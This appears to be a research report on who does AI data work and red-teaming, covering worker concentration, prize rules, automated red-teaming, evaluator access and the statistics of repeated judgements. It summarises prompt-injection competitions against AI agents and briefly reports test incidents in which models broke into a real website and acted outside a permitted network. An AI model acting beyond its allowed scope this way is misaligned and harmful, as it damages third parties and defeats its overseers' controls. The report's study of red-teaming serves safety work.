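Qualified applicants compete with many other qualified people for this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent holders of advanced degrees. Katya applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three. Doctorates are more common among people looking for this work than in the population as a whole.

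Expert tasks can also run out as models improve. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics worked steadily for a year writing rubrics for questions that models got wrong. In late 2025 the models began to find the right papers on even obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and the linguist went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Others on the project had the same trouble, and the project ended. Five months later the linguist was still out of work, while vendors were advertising for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

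A project like this can stop well before the model knows everything the expert does, because the developer can decide that the next failure isn't worth the cost of finding it. An expert paid $2,000 a week costs $500 per rubric when writing four a week, but $2,000 per rubric when writing only one. Developers can respond by setting harder tasks, such as the imaginary workplaces, or by moving to another profession, so total demand for experts can keep growing while individual experts lose their work.

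### Upwork contracts after ChatGPT

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for a broader loss in the value of expertise among 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. "Human capital" here covers the self-description, credentials and site reputation in a freelancer's profile. They ranked job categories by exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time. Photography had almost no exposure, and translation had the most.

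For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts a freelancer's demand, measured as ln(1 + number of contracts), and divided the prediction into parts:

predicted demand = average + self-description + credentials + reputation + price

Each part is a Shapley value. It measures how much the prediction changes when the model receives that piece of information, averaged over the possible combinations of the other pieces.

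After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the three human-capital parts together fell by 7.8% in the most exposed category compared with an unexposed one, and the price part rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients gave less weight to human capital and more to price, as if freelancers' work had become a standard commodity.

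The 7.8% fall does not by itself show that clients care less about expertise. The parts have to add up to predicted demand, and actual demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed category, so some decline was automatic, as the researchers acknowledge. Profiles also reveal a freelancer's occupation. If clients need fewer translators, the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts and the self-description part will fall, even if clients value a translator's degree as much as ever.

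Comparing freelancers within the same category gives better evidence. Freelancers with strong profiles had more work than those with weak ones, but this gap narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, though the shift was clear only in the last four quarters, when it reached about 8%.

Even this comparison may exaggerate the change, because the study measures demand on a logarithmic scale. A freelancer who goes from 20 contracts to 10 loses 0.65 on that scale, while one who goes from 2 to 1 loses 0.41, although both have lost half their work. A general fall in demand can therefore narrow the gap even if clients' preferences don't change.

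The commoditisation, if it is real, is compatible with the growth of expert data work. A client who needs a competent translation can now get one from a cheaper freelancer who uses a chatbot, but a developer looking for the chatbot's mistakes needs someone skilled enough to recognise them. Translators may lose clients on Upwork and find work with a data vendor, then lose that work too once the model has learned enough.

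The extra money in AI-related freelance jobs seems to come mainly from larger projects rather than higher hourly rates. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI and Upwork that compared job postings within the same line of work and the same month. AI-related postings had 52% larger fixed budgets but only 1.5% higher hourly rates. AI-related hourly contracts also involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

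### Concentration by country in each tier

Whether expert work is more concentrated by country than simple labelling probably depends on the profession. A vendor has to find most of its American civil rights lawyers in the United States, but mathematicians and geophysicists work in many countries. Simple labelling could be more concentrated than expert work if vendors put all of it in two or three countries.

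Job listings can't show where the workers in each tier live. AITraining.jobs classes 96% of its 4,968 listings as remote but only 18% as open worldwide, and these figures combine all the tiers. Listings also show who may apply, not who is hired. Mercor's geophysics job, for example, is open to applicants in most countries, but everyone hired could come from the same one.

To compare the tiers, a researcher would need the hours worked and money paid in each one, broken down by the worker's country of residence. Vendors should have most of this in their payment records. They would also have to classify the work by task rather than by the worker's profession, since a graphic designer tagging videos belongs with the general annotators. And they would need a shared, anonymous identifier for each worker, so that someone who works for four vendors is counted once.

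## How much red-teaming is done by a few people?

Data vendors rarely disclose how much work each person does, but researchers have published such figures for two red-teaming exercises. In both, about 50 people made roughly 80% or more of the attempts.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers in the United States to make Anthropic's models say harmful things in short conversations. About 50 of the 324 workers made about 80% of the attempts. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers on Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers who finished one could take another.

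Gray Swan, an AI security company, held the other exercise, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without telling the user. Participants could switch freely among 41 scenarios and 13 models, whose names Gray Swan hid. They saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of each total.

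The averages for the 2026 competition follow from these figures:

- Top 50: 0.88 × 271,588 ≈ 239,000 attempts, and 239,000 / 50 ≈ 4,780 each.
- The other 414: 271,588 − 239,000 ≈ 32,600 attempts, and 32,600 / 414 ≈ 79 each.

The same steps give the averages for 2022.

| | Anthropic (2022) | Gray Swan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 324 | 464 |
| Top 50 as a share of participants | 15% | 11% |
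| Top 50's share of attempts | about 80% | about 88% |
| Average attempts, top 50 | 623 | 4,780 |
| Average attempts, everyone else | 28 | 79 |
| Ratio of the two averages | 22 | 61 |

An attempt was a whole conversation in 2022 but a single attack in 2026, so the ratios are easier to compare than the numbers of attempts. By this measure the 2026 competition was more concentrated, because its top 50 were a smaller fraction of the participants and did a larger share of the work. The ratio of 61 is approximate, since it would be 55 if the top 50's share were 87% and 67 if it were 89%.

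These averages also hide differences within each group. Dziemian and colleagues mention a long tail of occasional contributors, so most of the 414 people outside the top 50 probably made fewer attempts than their group's average of 79. An overall average is even less informative. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same competition as more than 250,000 attempts from more than 400 participants, which suggests about 600 attempts per person. That is roughly an eighth of the average for the top 50 and more than seven times the average for everyone else.

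The top share also sets a lower limit on the Herfindahl index. The index is lowest if everyone within each group made the same number of attempts:

50 × (0.88/50)² + 414 × (0.12/414)² ≈ 0.0155

Dividing 1 by this gives about 64, so the work was at least as concentrated among the 464 participants as it would be among 64 people contributing equally. The equivalent figure for Anthropic's 324 workers is 77.

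### Effort and skill

In the 2026 competition, a few people made most of the successful attacks, and this seems to be mostly because they tried more often rather than because they were better at it. The 50 people with the most attempts made about 88% of all attempts. They had at most about 88% of the successes, because that was the share of the 50 people with the most successes. Their success rate was therefore no higher than the average of about 3.2%, apart from rounding.

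This comparison could be unfair to people who chose harder targets, because success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Skill may also affect effort, since someone who never succeeds is likely to give up.

Also, not every attempt is a new idea. The researchers removed exact repeats only within the same model and scenario, so pasting one text into all 13 models counts as 13 attempts. An average of 4,780 attempts in three weeks is about 230 a day, which suggests that many were copies or slight variations.

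Individual ability may matter more for unusual discoveries. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of these groups each came from one person. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If its author hadn't entered the competition, the other participants might not have found it. But nine people contributed to the fifth group, so someone else could have found it eventually.

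Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's effectiveness directly. They used a mixed-effects model, which is a regression with a separate term for each person:

harmlessness score = average + model attacked + stated aim + platform + person + chance

A reward model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation. The person term measures how far a worker's scores differed from what the other factors would predict. Only some workers were especially effective. The study ranks workers separately by effectiveness and by number of attempts, so the rankings don't show whether the 50 workers who made the most attempts were also the most effective.

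### Do the busiest people change the results?

In the 2022 study's main results, models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. A few prolific workers could have distorted this comparison if, for example, a very effective one had mostly attacked small models. Anthropic reduced this risk by assigning models to workers at random. The main results also held when the regression included the term for individual workers.

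This check is useful, but it assumes that an above-average worker beats the average by the same amount against every model. It also can't show what different people would have found. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. Anthropic's own staff also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.

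The busiest workers probably had a large influence on safety training too. At each turn, workers chose the more harmful of two replies, using their own idea of harm. Anthropic trained the reward model on the choices from 17,739 attempts on one model. If the top 50 workers made 80% of those attempts, as they did overall, they made about 14,200. Their opinions about harm therefore affected both the models Anthropic trained with the reward model's scores and the measurement of how safe those models were.

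Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influence the results of the 2026 competition. They also give some evidence that the ranking of models is sound. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and the success rate of attacks on a model had no clear relationship with its number of attackers.

But a count of attackers gives someone who tried once the same weight as someone who tried thousands of times. Recalculating the ranking without the busiest 50 people, or with equal weight for every participant, would be more convincing.

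Findings about which kinds of attack are common or effective may depend more on a few people. One participant can make many attempts of the same kind, and the researchers left these in the data because they saw no clear way to correct for them. They also selected 2,679 successful attacks for testing models, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, but they don't mention a limit per participant.

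### Pay, prizes and leaderboards

Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each task of five conversations. At that rate, 623 attempts would earn about $900 to $1,200, while 28 attempts would earn about $50. Paying by the task rewards speed, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template with different words filled in, which produced many attempts of little value. The work became highly concentrated even though Anthropic offered a flat rate instead of prizes. Letting people do as much or as little as they like may be enough to cause this concentration.

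*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, a competition Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. It reports that almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded.

The prize pool was $171,800. Gray Swan set aside half of it for the people with the most successes, or "breaks":

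| Period | Who could win | Total prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First and second weeks | Top 40 each week | $21,000 |
| Third week | Top 60 | $20,000 |
| Whole competition | Top 100 | $45,000 |

Each participant got credit only once for breaking a given model in a given scenario, and ties went to the faster person. The one-credit limit encouraged people to try different models and scenarios instead of repeating one success. But 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, so it also favoured people with a lot of free time.

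Ranked prizes probably widen the gap in effort, because someone in 45th place has a good reason to keep going and someone in 600th place has almost none. Weekly prizes partly offset this by giving people who start late another chance.

Gray Swan offered another $45,000 for the number of breaks, including a $15,000 pool that it divided in proportion to how many each participant made. If participants made 10,000 qualifying breaks in total, each break would be worth $1.50, whoever made it. This gives people with low rankings a reason to continue, though the most prolific participants still earn the most.

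Gray Swan awarded cash to 161 people, about 8% of participants, who won an average of about $1,070 each. Some prizes went to first-time participants and to the first person to break a particular model in a particular scenario. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that co-sponsored the competition. One person who tied for first later joined Gray Swan as a red-team engineer, so a high ranking can lead to more work, as early reviews do for freelancers.

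According to Gray Swan, one participant had 924 unique breaks and came fourth on speed. At least four people therefore had 924. Together they had at least 3,696 successes, or about 6% of the total, but were only 0.2% of participants. Because this is a minimum for four people, it can't be compared directly with the top-50 share in the 2026 competition.

The number 924 is 21 × 44, so the leaders had probably broken 21 of the 22 models in all 44 scenarios. The remaining model may not have counted because it was added to the competition late. Once several people have a perfect score, the leaderboard ranks them only by speed and no longer shows who could find something new.

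For the hacking conference DEF CON 33 in 2025, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges, so participants gained little from submitting many similar entries. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) had a $100,000 prize pool but required traditional hacking skills as well as knowledge of AI, which limited who could compete.

These competitions differed in difficulty, length and audience as well as prize rules, so comparing them wouldn't show how much the rules matter. Gray Swan could find out by randomly assigning entrants to ranked, proportional or judged prizes for the same scenarios and comparing the top entrants' shares.

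### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming no longer requires a person to write every attack. In automated red-teaming, one AI model typically attacks another, following instructions that a person wrote. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 were manual. These numbers describe publications and don't measure how much of each kind of red-teaming companies do.

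Feffer and colleagues tested how much those instructions matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's 2022 study. An AI model rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the responses, 20,812 of which were usable.

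| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower category of harm | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of detail depended on the kind of harm. Naming one specific harm gave the highest success rate for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but the lowest for physical harm and harm to autonomy.

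The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The researchers chose the kind of harm and the level of detail for each version, but took the examples and definitions from the five original sets. Sets with examples may have differed from the others in ways that also affected success. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target, but there were still only five original sets.

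The choice of target model affected success slightly more than the kind of harm did. A typical difference between targets (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20%. Together, the factors in the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in success.

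Feffer and colleagues conclude that people still have substantial influence over automated red-teaming through the instructions they write. This influence could be more concentrated than in a competition, because if a company uses only one set of instructions, the people who wrote it influence every attack. Each of the five original sets was the starting point for 4,500 attacks, about as many as an average top-50 participant made in the 2026 competition.

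The people who write the instructions have the most influence over what the exercise tests for. If the instructions mention only physical harm, finding no psychological harm is very weak evidence that the model is safe in that respect. But whoever chooses the attacking model and decides what counts as a success also has influence. In these simulations, one judging model and one cutoff score determined every result.

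Organisers of manual exercises have this influence too. In 2022, Anthropic gave its workers a short list of suggested topics but let them choose their own. In the 2026 competition, Gray Swan and its partners wrote the scenarios, so participants decided how to attack but not which harms to look for.

Automation doesn't necessarily leave these decisions to fewer people. Feffer and colleagues note that rewriting instructions takes almost no work compared with building a stronger attacking system. A company could therefore collect instructions from 50 people with different concerns and run the same number of attacks from each set. Feffer and colleagues don't count how many people write instructions across the industry, and some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

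## Where are red-teamers and professional evaluators based, and how are they chosen?

Anyone with an account can try to make a public chatbot misbehave. But a lot of red-teaming and evaluation happens before a model is released, when only people with access from the developer can do it. They get that access in seven main ways.

| Route | Who gets in | Access to the model | What limits entry |
|---|---|---|---|
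| Company staff | People the developer employs | Often its internal workings | Hiring |
| Contracted experts | People the developer invites, or selects from applicants | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Credentials, contacts, confidentiality |
| Vendor workers and crowdworkers | People a vendor or platform recruits | Usually only inputs and outputs | Location, language, qualification tests |
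| Competition entrants | People who sign up | The organiser's interface, sometimes with model names hidden | Skill and free time |
| Volunteers at events | People who attend | Short sessions | Travel |
| Government institute staff | Civil servants and specialists | Versions before release | Citizenship or security checks, office attendance |
| Independent evaluators | Staff of organisations the developer works with | Versions before release, mostly inputs and outputs | The developer's consent, confidentiality |

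People can move between routes, as the competitor who became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan did.

### Staff, invited experts and crowds

Employees usually understand how models work, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and that their employers don't reward such training. Employees may also be unable to refuse when a manager asks them to red-team.

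Developers bring in outside experts partly to fill these gaps. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. A year later, more than 100 external red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Together they spoke 45 languages and had "geographic backgrounds" in 29 countries, and they had access to successive versions of the model for several months.

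This is one of the few published figures on red-teamers' countries, and it is compatible with almost any distribution. Suppose that exactly 100 people took part and each had a background in one country. If three or four people came from each of the 29 countries, the Herfindahl index would be close to its minimum of 1/29 = 0.034. If 72 came from one country and one from each of the other 28, the index would be 0.72² + 28 × 0.01² = 0.52. A tester's "background" may also differ from where they live.

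Developers choose experts to match the risks they want to test. OpenAI says its internal teams set the first priorities, which guide the choice of external red-teamers, who then refine or widen the focus. The company is therefore unlikely to invite a specialist in a risk that none of its staff has thought of. Open applications help a little. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models. This gives people without contacts at OpenAI a chance, though the company still decides whom to accept.

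Some of this work requires a version of the model that few people are allowed to use, so a company could hardly give it to the lowest bidder on a freelance marketplace. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried out biological scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They used a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

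Crowdsourced red-teamers get less access than experts, which affects what they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises that companies and event organisers had described publicly. Crowdsourced teams worked under time limits and mostly tested risks where attacks succeeded easily. Expert teams had fewer limits on time and computing power, sometimes received models without safeguards, and examined other risks in more detail. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but time limits plausibly affect what testers try, since someone with an hour will probably not attempt an attack that takes a week to develop.

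Gillespie and colleagues also see companies increasingly passing red-teaming to data vendors, often overseas. They don't estimate how much has moved, and outsourced red-teaming can also stay in one rich country, as it did with Anthropic's 2022 crowd. Smaller AI companies that can't afford their own red team may hire specialist security firms.

In 2023, the hacking conference DEF CON opened red-teaming to a much wider range of people. More than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading models produce harmful content. They included security consultants and doctoral students, as well as novices and children, who could take part because the organisers had removed much of the technical difficulty. But volunteers had to travel to Las Vegas, which is much easier for people in the United States than for people in countries such as Nigeria.

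Online competitions require no travel, but they may become harder for newcomers as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of automated prompt-injection attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. These attacks hide malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A human attacker facing the same odds would need about 476 attempts on average for one success, up from 27, and many beginners would give up long before that. The automated attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's red-teaming agent, so a list of human testers and their countries would leave out an important part of the testing. OpenAI also ran tests with Gray Swan.

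### Independent evaluators

OpenAI's outside evaluators include METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, and SecureBio, which has a test of practical virology. OpenAI has also worked with Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Irregular, a cybersecurity company. METR began in Berkeley, California, near several of the largest AI developers, and Apollo Research began in London. Their employees, and any specialists they hire for a particular test, may work outside these offices.

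An evaluator's office matters less than what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, and they get minimal information about how the company built and tested it.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and get substantial information.
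- With white-box access, they can examine all of its internal workings and retrain it, and they get comprehensive information.

Outside evaluators often get only the first level of access, and only briefly. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such short access favours organisations that already have their tests prepared. A new group with a good idea would spend much of the week getting its software to run.

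Developers set these limits because wider access carries risks. An evaluator with grey-box access could use the probabilities to work out the model's size and design, which competitors would like to know. One with a helpful-only model could ask it for help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally pass knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with secure interfaces, temporary accounts and contracts, but setting them up takes staff time.

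Such set-up work gives developers a reason to reuse evaluators they already know. Suppose a developer spends six weeks of staff time vetting a new evaluator and arranging secure access, then one week supporting each test. Testing four models would take 6 + 4 = 10 weeks of staff time with the same evaluator and 4 × 7 = 28 weeks with a different one each time. Staying with the first evaluator would save 18 weeks, even if the other three were just as good. The result resembles cumulative advantage on freelance platforms, but it comes from avoiding repeated set-up work rather than from reviews.

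Confidentiality makes it harder for new evaluators to catch up with established ones. OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications. In the contract excerpts it has released, confidential information includes the evaluator's work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments after OpenAI's review, so other developers can judge their work. An individual who tested a model under similar terms may have no published work to show. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, also name non-disclosure agreements as a reason outsiders know little about red-teamers and how companies select them.

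Lack of pay is less of an obstacle than it was. Gillespie and colleagues describe experts whom companies rewarded with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. By late 2025 OpenAI offered compensation to all its third-party assessors, whatever their results, although this could take the form of credits for using its models. Some assessors decline the compensation.

The same few evaluators test models from several companies, so one mistake can affect all of those companies. In July 2026 the evaluator Irregular ran a hacking exercise that it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration error left the connection open, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. In a separate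 test at the UK AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and another developer acted outside the permitted network.

OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it isolates and monitors them, and how it decides when to stop them. Stricter terms would make testing safer, but an established organisation with security staff could probably meet them more easily than a university group could.

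### Government institutes

Government institutes publish their hiring rules, so their limits on entry are easier to see. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, offers researchers £65,000 to £145,000 a year and access to several companies' models before release. The institute looks for practical research experience with language models and publications at leading conferences. Staff work in London or, in some cases, at government offices in six other British cities, with occasional remote work abroad.

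The institute may be able to hire people of any nationality. Successful applicants have to pass a criminal-record check and basic security vetting, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. A Kenyan researcher could therefore get the job, but would normally have to move to Britain.

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name probably changed because President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

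NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists the centre's offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. Employees must be US citizens and work in person, though the centre may make other arrangements for people who aren't employees. At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring. Nine months earlier, NIST had advertised for an AI research scientist in either city, at $120,579 to $195,200 a year.

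Some posts have a much stricter requirement. CAISI accepted applications to lead its chemical and biological evaluations only from people who already held a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. People generally get this clearance through a job with the government or a government contractor. An outstanding biologist who has always worked at a university would probably not have it, and couldn't get it in time to apply.

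Japan, Singapore and South Korea also set up public AI safety institutes in 2024. Japan's is in Tokyo, Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's opened in Seongnam, near Seoul. Including them on a map of evaluation bodies makes the work look less concentrated in the US and UK, but such a map gives an institute with ten staff the same weight as one with hundreds.

### Red-teamers in China

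China also has red-teamers, whom a map of these institutes would miss. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it: five in-house red-teamers, three engineers who also red-teamed, five university researchers, two people at outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems, a product manager, and an outside expert in crisis management.

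More than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often goes to students, recent graduates and women, who have little authority in their organisations. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers who defended the system. One of the outsourcing firms also recruited people who were good at disrupting AI systems, whom it called "high-quality users", and placed them among its professional staff.

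Managers also affected who did particular tasks. At an e-commerce company, the team that checked AI-generated pornography was at first mostly male. Men who found the work disturbing left or moved to other tasks, and managers replaced them with women, whom they thought less likely to quit. An engineer on the team said that all new female red-teamers were now assigned to this work.

Part of the job depends on knowing the local language and regulations. The crisis-management expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Even a skilled American security researcher would be of little use for this task without Chinese, so the work draws on a largely separate national workforce even without a citizenship rule.

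The interviews can't show how large this workforce is. The researchers found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. This is a sensible way to reach people whose employers discourage publicity, but acquaintances often have similar jobs, so the sample may over-represent some kinds of worker. Five of the 17 participants (29%) were university researchers, but the share among all red-teamers in China could be different. The study also has no comparison group abroad, so it can't show whether Chinese companies rely on interns more than American ones do.

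### Would the work cluster anyway?

Freelance work clusters partly because people learn scarce skills where others already have them, and the same should apply to red-teaming. Someone who works near AI developers can learn which attacks succeed, meet the people who choose testers, and move between a company, an evaluator and a government institute. The UK institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. CAISI's San Francisco office may make such moves easier in the United States, although the centre could have chosen the location for other reasons.

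Newcomers to freelance platforms can make up for a missing job history by charging less, but evaluators cannot make up for the wrong citizenship or a missing clearance with a lower price. A developer that fears a leak is also unlikely to accept an unknown evaluator because of a low fee. A freelancer rejected by one client can apply to thousands of others, while someone who wants to test an unreleased model needs the consent of the one company that has it.

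These rules apply to particular jobs and don't show where most red-teamers live. Some of the best-known evaluation bodies are in the United States and Britain, but that isn't evidence that people living there do most of the world's red-teaming, because a list of offices leaves out people such as a competition entrant in Indonesia or a vendor's employee in Kenya. The available figures also can't show whether the work is becoming more international. OpenAI's figure of 29 countries covers the people who tested one model in 2024, and a figure for a later model would be comparable only if it counted the same kinds of tester and defined "background" in the same way.

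Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so they offer a way to separate the effect of access from that of expertise. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026, and the American centre has since assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A university in Nairobi could test the same model without asking Z.ai. If tests of open-weight models came from many more countries than tests of closed ones, access would be an important cause of the clustering.

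Even then, the cost of computing could keep people out. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts to review the method and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations other than the major AI developers had the infrastructure and skills to do so.

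## When does it matter that few or similar people make the judgements?

Developers can't open every test to everyone, so some judgements will always come from a small group. How much harm this does depends on what the judgements are for. To estimate a population's opinion, such as which jokes users find offensive, a developer needs people who represent that population. When it is looking for a fault, such as a way to trick a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, it only needs one person to find it.

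### How much repeated judgements are worth

Two judgements by the same person usually have more in common than two by different people, because someone who is strict about rudeness tends to be strict in every conversation. The correlation within a person, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if a person's judgements are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if they are as alike as possible. When each person makes m judgements, the design effect is

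design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

Suppose a developer buys 40,000 judgements and ρ is 0.05. If 50 people make 800 each, the design effect is 1 + 799 × 0.05 = 40.95, and the effective sample size is about 977. If 2,000 people make 20 each, the design effect is 1.95 and the effective sample size is about 20,500. When opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points with 50 people and 0.7 with 2,000.

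More judgements from the same 50 people help little. They can't raise the effective sample size above 50/ρ, or 1,000, because they only measure the same 50 opinions more exactly.

Unequal contributions make the effective sample smaller. In the formula, m becomes Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of judgements by person i. This equals the total number of judgements multiplied by the Herfindahl index, so the concentration of the work directly affects precision. In one case in the table, as in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming, 50 of the 324 people did about 80% of the work.

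| People | Judgements | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, equal shares | 40,000 | 977 |
| The same 50, equal shares | 80,000 | 988 |
| 100, equal shares | 80,000 | 1,954 |
| 324, of whom 50 make 80% | 40,000 | 1,490 |
| 324, equal shares | 40,000 | 5,616 |
| 2,000, equal shares | 40,000 | 20,513 |

A developer can recover much of the loss in the fourth row by averaging each person's judgements before averaging across people. This raises the effective sample size from 1,490 to about 4,170, because the busiest 50 people no longer outweigh everyone else.

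The results depend heavily on ρ, which varies between tasks. With 50 people and 40,000 judgements, the effective sample size would be about 4,450 if ρ were 0.01 and 250 if it were 0.2. A developer can estimate ρ only if its records show which judgements came from the same person.

The formula also assumes that different people's judgements are independent, which may be wrong if they share a country or a profession. Suppose two judgements by different people from the same country have a correlation of just 0.01. For estimating opinion across many countries, the effective sample size is then given by

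1 / effective size = 0.01/C + 0.04/K + 0.95/N

with C countries, K people and N judgements, all in equal shares. The 2,000 people who were worth 20,500 independent judgements are now worth about 100 if they all come from one country, and about 490 if they come from five. (This treats the countries as a random sample in which each counts equally.) Recruiting more people in the same country can make an estimate of that country's opinion very precise, but it can't turn it into an estimate of the world's.

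The problem is worse with automated judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* finds that ten ratings of an item by the same AI model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Correlation between judgements isn't always a problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and found that grouping the votes by prompt barely changed the margin of error. People there rarely judged the same prompt twice. But the paper's check didn't group votes by voter, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a few people voting very often.

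### Three annotators and eight models

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) report an audit of their own benchmark. Eight AI models had summarised the same 290 sentences as emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers had rated every summary, for a total of 6,960 ratings.

The usual analysis tests only whether the same three annotators would give similar results on other sentences. It found a significant difference between the two models in 19 of the 28 pairs. When the researchers treated the three annotators as a sample of all possible annotators, none of the differences was significant. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when they left out one annotator and last when they left out another.

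The study estimated that ranking the models reliably would take 27 annotators for the same sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 could be too few, because the annotators' disagreements could by themselves have produced the differences between the models. But matching emojis to emotions is unusually subjective, and these annotators agreed barely more often than they would have by chance, so a task like checking arithmetic would need far fewer people.

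### Looking for faults

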